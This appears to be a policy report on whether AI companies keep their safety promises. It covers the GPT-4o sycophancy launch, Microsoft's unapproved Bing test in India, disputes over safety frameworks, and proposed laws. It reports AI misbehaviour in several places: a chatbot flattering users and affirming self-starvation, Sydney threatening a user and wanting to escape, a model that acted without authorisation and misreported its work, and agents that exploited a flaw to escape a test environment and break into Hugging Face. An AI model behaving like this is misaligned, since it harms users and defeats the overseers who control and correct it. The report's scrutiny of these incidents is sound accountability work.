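The weight starts at 0.2, and two teams each propose a change that would raise it by 0.1. Each team tests only its own change, sees that the frank answer still scores higher, and reports no problem. With both changes the weight is 0.4, just above the 0.375 at which the two answers tie. OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened, with changes that had each looked beneficial combining to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

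OpenAI could still have caught the problem when it tested the combined model, but the results of its automated behaviour tests generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, and in this case the user was the person at risk. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

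Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks", said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call".

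OpenAI had reason to check more carefully for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and some of the company's researchers were working on emotional reliance, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. Even well-funded research can make no difference to a product if nobody turns it into a test that a model has to pass.

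OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on a Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days could expose many people to the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one of the worse exchanges, which Bloomberg had reported. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." Because the user was pretending, the exchange shows that the model would say dangerous things but not that it injured anyone.

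This case is the best evidence that overriding testers led to a worse release, because the testers' doubts, the decision to launch and the bad replies all concerned the model's manner with users, and OpenAI admits the connection. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI gave safety work too few resources. The company's account doesn't mention a deadline or a shortage of staff, and the testers evidently had enough time to notice a problem. They lacked the power to stop the launch when users' approval, a product measure, favored it. xAI described a similar conflict when it blamed Grok's July 2025 posts partly on instructions meant to keep replies engaging.

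The decision can be partly defended. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say how often testers had raised similar doubts about versions that turned out fine. If they did so every time, their doubts gave little warning of a problem.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had taken unauthorised actions and reported its own work inaccurately, which is the kind of decision the company had promised to make.

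Less than two weeks before the update, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its Preparedness Framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that this was a mistake and wondered whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". A safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, partly because it is hard to test for before release. The update exposed a gap in that approach, because terms of service restrain users and the fault was in the model. But tests for persuasion might well have missed the fault too, because a model can agree with everybody without changing anyone's mind.

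### Bing in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint process for reviewing powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says the Deployment Safety Board, which carries out these reviews, looks at what a model can do and reviewed GPT-4, among others. A year later Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval for the test. Some OpenAI staff believed that the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. According to a June 2024 New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the test had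 used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later reversed itself, and in August, Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, asked Altman about Microsoft's "admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval.

The evidence that somebody broke the rule is stronger here than in most of this report's cases, because the company first denied it and later conceded it. It is less clear who knew about the test. OpenAI's directors, who could have demanded an explanation, apparently did not know. Altman had briefed them for hours without mentioning the test, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard of it only when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked about "the breach" in India, according to the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

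The directors had another reason to distrust what they heard about reviews. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* takes this account from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

At least one user in India, Deepa Gupta, complained publicly, writing on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it allegedly replied that nobody would listen and "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resemble what users saw after Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. That chatbot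 told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said of Roose's exchange that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Gupta had written to Microsoft from outside the lab more than two months before the launch. The company's representative on the forum seemed to have no idea what Gupta was talking about, according to Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who found the post. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, had also cautioned the company about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers from the early model.

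If these reports are right, Microsoft had warnings of the fault that later embarrassed it. But skipping the review may not have caused the problem. According to Shaw, a predecessor to the safety board reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023, and the chatbot still behaved badly. An earlier review could also have missed the fault. The unapproved test gave Microsoft a chance to find it, and doing so little about what users reported was more damaging than skipping the review.

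Gupta may also have been talking to a different model. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. That statement may have been incomplete, since Microsoft made it before its admission about GPT-4, but it leaves some doubt about whether the November complaint came from the test that broke the rule.

### Three companies and their own frameworks

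The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, has accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of releasing models in breach of their own frameworks. Gallagher sets out the charges and the companies' answers. The group has a reason to interpret the frameworks strictly because it wants stronger outside rules, but the companies have an even stronger reason to interpret them loosely.

xAI's case is the simplest because the rule was a number. In August 2025 the company published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply, because the model was for writing code.

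A coding tool can lie about its work, for example by reporting that a program passed tests the tool never ran, even though people don't usually ask it about politics or medicine. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control of a model is greater when it acts for its users, as coding agents do. Gallagher describes the limit as covering any model, with no exception for coding, and an exception that a company mentions only after it needs one is not very convincing.

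If the limit did apply, xAI could not have released the model in that form without breaking it. That makes this case stronger evidence than the other two, though no injury or accident has been reported in connection with it. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just within the limit. The rule may have led the company to make its models more honest, or only to train them until they passed the test.

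In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first it classified as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project says this classification required safeguards against misalignment, but the meaning of the sentence setting out that requirement is disputed. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but it acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

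OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was clear. Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards may never take effect, because the company says it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. Its 2025 framework also did not formally track long-range autonomy as a danger.

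Google's case is harder to judge. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new evaluations.

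A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run more evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been using this new model.

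The scores make the update look bigger than it was, because they compare a mode that reasons for longer with a model that does not. The fair comparison is with the previous Deep Think. Even so, Google's first answer was weak, since its rule depends on performance and not on whether the underlying model is new. Its second answer is a good defence if it is true, because then Google did test the model and its only failure was to publish the results late. Outsiders went without the results for a week, but users faced no greater risk.

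### GPT-4o's launch and shorter tests

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. GPT-4o was an early trial of that promise. Three people told the Washington Post, in a report that the Sun Journal carried, that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May 2024 launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

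The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that the tests took one week and quotes one of the Post's sources as saying, "We basically failed at the process." Fortune later reported nine days. The two figures could describe the same period, since nine days can include seven working days.

Neither figure covers all the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May. Their work continued until late June, probably in part because OpenAI had yet to release the model's voice features. The week or so of testing was for the catastrophic risks in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI itself considers the gravest.

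OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that the company had completed all the tests, but on a compressed timetable. That account is good evidence that the launch date took time from safety work, but poor evidence that users got a worse model, because nobody has pointed to a danger that another month of tests would have found.

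In June 2024, a month before the Post's report, Hilton called the framework "well-drafted and thorough" but said that the teams carrying it out "may have little recourse" if they don't get enough time. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* reproduces his statement. Under the exit terms and confidentiality agreements of the time, an employee who thought a week was too short could complain to the company, but took a serious risk by complaining to anyone else.

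In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some of its newest models from months to days. OpenAI's defence, set out in a framework it published that month, was that automation had made its testing more efficient. But automated tests are less useful for finding faults that nobody has written a test for, such as the flattery OpenAI found in a version of GPT-4o later that month.

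By 2026, as Mark Chen told staff, OpenAI was releasing models even faster, but it was also more willing to hold them back than it had been in 2024. In August it delayed a model called Astra while it worked to strengthen its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the following month it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A short test matters less if the company will postpone the launch when the result is bad.

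### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which did the most obvious harm of any incident in this group and led OpenAI to delay Astra. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's rules required it to pause their development. That would be a serious breach if OpenAI already knew what the models could do, but it may have first learned this from the break-in.

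After the break-in, fifteen Republican attorneys general warned OpenAI that it might have broken the law and told it to keep its records, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted Altman to testify about "what went wrong", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate. But nobody who investigated the break-in seems to have publicly blamed it on a shortage of safety staff or compute. METR's investigation focused on what the agents had done and why.

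The case ranks last, despite the harm, because the harm occurred during testing and did not result from OpenAI releasing a product too early. The strongest link to neglected safety work is the gap in monitoring, which staff had worried about in emails and OpenAI later admitted. A company might leave such a gap to save compute, but if OpenAI's explanation is right, the company misjudged where the danger lay.

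## Would proposed rules protect safety work?

In most of the disputes over broken safety promises, the company had both written the rule and judged whether it had kept it. Lawmakers, researchers and state attorneys general have tried to change that. Few of their measures would give a safety team compute or staff, but most make it riskier for a company to rush a release or quietly rewrite a promise, which may protect those resources indirectly.

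| Measure | What it protects most directly | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of research spending | Money and compute | Proposal |
| Resource duty in the EU's code of practice | Staff, money and compute | Applies to companies that signed |
| California's SB 53 | Published promises | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published promises | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
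| Independent audits | Honest reporting | Mostly voluntary |
| Whistleblower rules in SB 53 | Freedom to report danger | In force |
| Board power to stop a release | Authority to delay | Agreed with OpenAI in 2025 |
| Lawsuits by California and by four nonprofits | Depends on what a court orders | Filed in November 2026 |

### A minimum share for safety

In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers wrote in *Science* that large technology companies and public funders should put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the only week for which the company has published a figure. If the one-third minimum applied to compute, Anthropic would have to raise that share more than fivefold. It might be closer to meeting a minimum based on spending, because salaries would count too.

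A floor also gives companies a legal incentive for safetywashing, because they can meet it by relabelling what they already do. Suppose a company spends $900 million on research, including $60 million on alignment and risk testing, and the floor requires $300 million for safety. It already spends $200 million on training its chatbot with human ratings, which began as a safety technique, and $40 million on content filters that it sells to business customers. If it calls both of these safety research, it meets the floor without paying for anything new. Anthropic's estimate is deliberately conservative, but the company might count more generously if the law penalised cautious counting.

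*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the kind of accounting that a floor would need. A company would log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, user, model and type of work. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think that a company under pressure could cheat the basic version, but that extra checks could hold the error to about 6%.

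The system's designers meant it to verify a slowdown. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. An error of six percentage points would hardly obscure that drop, but it would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share. A cap on capabilities research wouldn't guarantee safety teams any compute either, since in the same example 51% of the compute goes to serving customers after the cut.

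A floor would have made the most difference to OpenAI's Superalignment team, provided that it applied every year and someone outside the company checked it. The 2023 pledge set a percentage but did not include a yearly requirement or an outside check.

### Europe's duty to provide resources

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing that team's complaint. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires management to make sure that the people responsible for serious risks get appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

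The word "appropriate" is the weak point. A company that gave its safety team 2% of its compute could call that appropriate, because the code doesn't specify a number. That claim would be harder to defend if the team's leaders had asked for more and managers had routinely refused, as people who knew the Superalignment team said happened there. A regulator could ask to see those requests. The duty also covers only people with assigned responsibility for risks from the company's models, so it might not have helped AGI Readiness, which worked largely on policy.

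Fines under the AI Act for makers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion. The European Commission was due to gain the power to impose these fines in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly it interprets "appropriate".

The code also sets some requirements for what a framework contains. One provision that METR quotes requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. If a model reaches the last tier, the company must therefore define another.

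### A legal changelog

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had vetoed a broader safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened experts to propose a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires such a company to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, comply with it and review it every year. If the company makes a "material" change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

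The law might have helped with OpenAI's April 2025 framework, in which the company narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models without noting this in its changelog. OpenAI would now have to justify that change if it was material. But the law does not define "material" or require a list of every edit, so a company could offer one general explanation for a long rewrite. It could also loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish the explanation four weeks later.

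Before SB 53 took effect, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own numerical limit on lying. This is the clearest case for the law, because the state could now seek a penalty for such a release, unless xAI persuaded a court that the limit never covered coding models. The law would be less useful when a company's rules are vague. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied the violation and blamed ambiguous wording.

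SB 53 also deals with late disclosure. A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Google released its Deep Think update without publishing new results. Whether that broke the rule would depend on whether the update was a substantial modification.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Gallagher contrasts this with Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was reportedly near $20 billion in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. As in the example of Alder and Birch, a fine changes a company's choice only if it outweighs the gain from rushing, and this one plainly would not for a major launch. A finding that a company had broken the law might cost it more, through lost customers and other lawsuits.

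New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Large developers must follow a published framework and republish it with a justification after material changes, according to the law firm Davis Polk. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's and gave the state's financial regulator rulemaking and enforcement powers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The regulator's new powers may matter more than the fines, because it can write more detailed rules without waiting for the legislature.

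### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher calls this document significantly thinner than the company's older Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines tiers of risk without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards at each tier. The detailed promises stayed in the older policy, which Anthropic did not submit for compliance.

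When Anthropic published the new framework, it said that much of it reflected practices the company had followed for years. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary account of best practice, which might go beyond the law or differ from it. Separating the two is sensible from a lawyer's point of view, because a company that puts its ambitions into a legally binding document risks a penalty each time it falls short, and so will probably write down fewer of them.

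However, SB 53 can make a company keep a promise only while the promise exists. The law cannot stop the company from withdrawing it, so it did little to constrain the largest retreat of 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, less than two months after the law took effect. The promise was in the voluntary policy, but even if it had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic would only have had to publish the change and its reasons, which it did anyway.

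### Models and incidents that the law may miss

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives New York's wording). That threshold is already out of date. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the state of the art. The figure includes training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One reader there thought Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold.

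Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as it had trained, or begun to train, one model above the threshold. But it would not have to publish risk summaries for models below the threshold, however capable they were. It publishes system cards for its models anyway, so the immediate effect may be small. A less forthcoming company could release capable models without summaries, perhaps without deliberately staying below the threshold, because better training methods keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

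The rules on reporting incidents also have a gap. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face break-in apparently met neither condition.

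A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED reports that OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. A company could argue that this does not meet the definition. A rule that required reports of every escape from a test environment would be much simpler to apply.

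### Audits, and who writes the standards

An auditor could quickly settle many of the factual disputes in these cases. With access to OpenAI's compute records, an auditor could have established in 2024 how much compute the Superalignment team received, and journalists would not have needed anonymous sources. SB 53 does not require such an audit. It requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors and to report how far they were involved with each model, but the company could apparently report that they were not involved at all.

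Anthropic has gone further voluntarily. It plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with about the same access as its own risk assessment staff, to verify safety practices and report incidents. METR had already completed a review there, between 12 August and 29 October 2026, of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR described its access as unprecedented in its report, which the German site uncutnews.ch reposted in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

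METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Some redaction is hard to avoid when rivals can read the report. A government inspector could see the unredacted version and at least give the public a second judgment to rely on.

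Gallagher argues that audits achieve little if the standard is weak. Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because, she writes, the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. She therefore wants minimum standards that companies do not write themselves.

According to Gallagher, the AI policy analyst Dean Ball thinks SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength. In his view, technical experts should lead because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. The 10²⁶ threshold, one of the few technical numbers in the law, supports his view because it was failing to cover leading models within about a year. A 2023 law that specified how to test models could have locked in methods that now miss the risks of agents.

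Ball argues against legislators writing the tests, but somebody else could write them. In American financial reporting, an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal agency oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, have proposed a looser system for AI, though no such system exists yet. The government would set the outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Competition could produce better tests, but companies might choose the most lenient body, so the government would need to be willing to withdraw a licence.

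An outside standard would probably have changed the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute the most, because OpenAI both wrote the disputed sentence and decided what it meant. If an outside body had set the standard, OpenAI could have asked it for a ruling before the release.

### Protection for people who speak up

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers with authority over them or the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to officers and directors. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed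 them anyway.

This would have helped staff who thought OpenAI was rushing its tests of GPT-4o in May 2024. If they had good reason to believe the rush created a serious danger, they could now tell the attorney general, and OpenAI could not use a contract to stop them.

The act's whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so a contractor might not qualify, nor might an engineer who noticed a fault in someone else's tests. A company that dissolved its safety teams and told everyone to care about safety could end up with fewer protected staff. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations. The act does not protect people who talk to journalists, as the sources on Superalignment did. A shortage of compute would be hard to report under these rules, because it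 may be neither a violation nor a specific danger.

### The board's power to stop a release

OpenAI needed the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure in 2025. California's Rob Bonta said his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). They included a committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. The committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, can order OpenAI to halt a release even when its own risk thresholds would allow it.

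On paper, this measure protects the authority to delay more strongly than any other discussed here. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, but this committee can give orders, and OpenAI cannot abolish it by editing a framework. However, the terms bind only OpenAI.

The committee can act only on what it knows. OpenAI's directors also had considerable power over the company in 2022, but apparently did not know about Microsoft's unapproved test in India. The testers who thought the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt "slightly off" might not have taken such a vague doubt to a board committee. A veto over releases also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the models.

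### Two lawsuits in November

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about a year after he accepted its restructuring. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the break-in on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and failed to follow its own internal policies. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

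The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53, under which the state could have sought only fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

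OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI company had identified. The company said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. It has also promised to invest "significantly more" in detecting and stopping misaligned behaviour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI describes its dealings with the state as constructive.

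The state's lawsuit could produce the evidence missing from the wider dispute. If it reaches the point where each side must hand over documents, the state could ask for budgets, requests for compute and the reasons managers gave for refusing them. Musk's lawsuit brought out useful testimony this way, even though he lost. OpenAI could avoid much of this disclosure by settling, and a settlement might not make the documents public.

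Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, had sued four days earlier under the same unfair competition law, asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms from AI, a claim presumably meant to show that they have standing to sue. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

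A complete halt would remove the pressure to release models, but it could also remove much of the revenue that funds safety research, and some of that research needs new models to study. A halt is also a lot to ask of one state judge. The judge seems more likely to set conditions for resuming training than to ban it, and conditions could do more for safety teams.

Florida is already seeking something similar. In September it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

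### Does punishing broken promises discourage them?

Some people who track companies' safety commitments worry that criticism and penalties fall on the wrong targets. A company that makes ten serious promises and breaks two is probably safer than one that makes none, but only the first has broken a promise. If regulators punish it for that, other companies will promise less.

A fine large enough to deter companies from breaking safety promises may also deter them from making those promises. Suppose a company expects to gain $2 million in goodwill by promising six weeks of tests before every launch, but thinks there is a 30% chance it will have to break that promise. If the fine is $1 million, the expected cost is $300,000 and the promise is worth making. A $10 million fine raises the expected cost to $3 million, which is more than the goodwill is worth, so the company makes no promise.

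Anthropic's compliance framework is some evidence that this happens. The company was less specific in the document that exposed it to penalties. It probably did this more to avoid a public finding that it had broken the law than to avoid the penalties themselves. Those were capped at $1 million, which Anthropic could easily afford, so they can't explain much of the difference on their own.

The objection is strong against laws that enforce whatever a company chooses to write, but much weaker against laws that set a minimum. If every large developer had to test for six weeks, the company in the example would gain nothing by staying silent, and a larger fine would only make it more careful. Ball's difficulty would remain, because someone has to choose the number of weeks and revise it when it becomes outdated.

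Leaving broken promises unpunished also does harm, for example to any researchers who stayed at OpenAI because of its 20% pledge. Critics can reduce the incentive to promise nothing by grading companies on a fixed list of practices and giving the lowest mark to those that neither promise a practice nor follow it. This works only if the promises are specific enough to check.

### Limits tied to safety results

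Some proposals would make a company's progress depend on its safety work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan explains that a company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone. A manager who refused chips to the safety team would then risk delaying the next model, which would protect the team better than an appeal to the company's conscience.

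Loss is an awkward measure for such a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. A limit on loss alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Companies could also set the safety milestones low, so someone outside would have to judge whether they had met them.

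### Prospects for federal law

Federal policy has mostly worked against state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but an act of Congress could. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

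Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most detailed proposal from an AI company on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its five parts:

- Companies would assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
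- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they advanced further.

The waiting period would protect time for testing, and the power to block would give safety staff's objections more weight. The plan sets no minimum level of spending, but embedded evaluators could at least see whether a safety team had the compute it was supposed to have. Unlike a rule limited to public releases, the plan would also have applied before the Hugging Face break-in.

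Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and does not want compliance to shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz agrees, and would accept federal law overriding state laws on subjects such as deepfakes, but not on the most advanced models. If Congress overrode SB 53 before setting a federal standard, companies might be free in the meantime to break frameworks they must now follow.

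*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics think they fall far short. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, which would make the allocation of safety resources at the frontier much less pressing.

Democrats won control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI, so a federal law is more likely than it was a year ago. Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves, though Boston 25 News reports that he has said he is open to more guardrails. A bill would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. A compromise might well combine some federal safety duties with limits on what states can do. Its effect on safety teams would depend on the duties. Requiring companies to publish a framework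 would add little to what California already has, but inspectors with access to compute records would be new.
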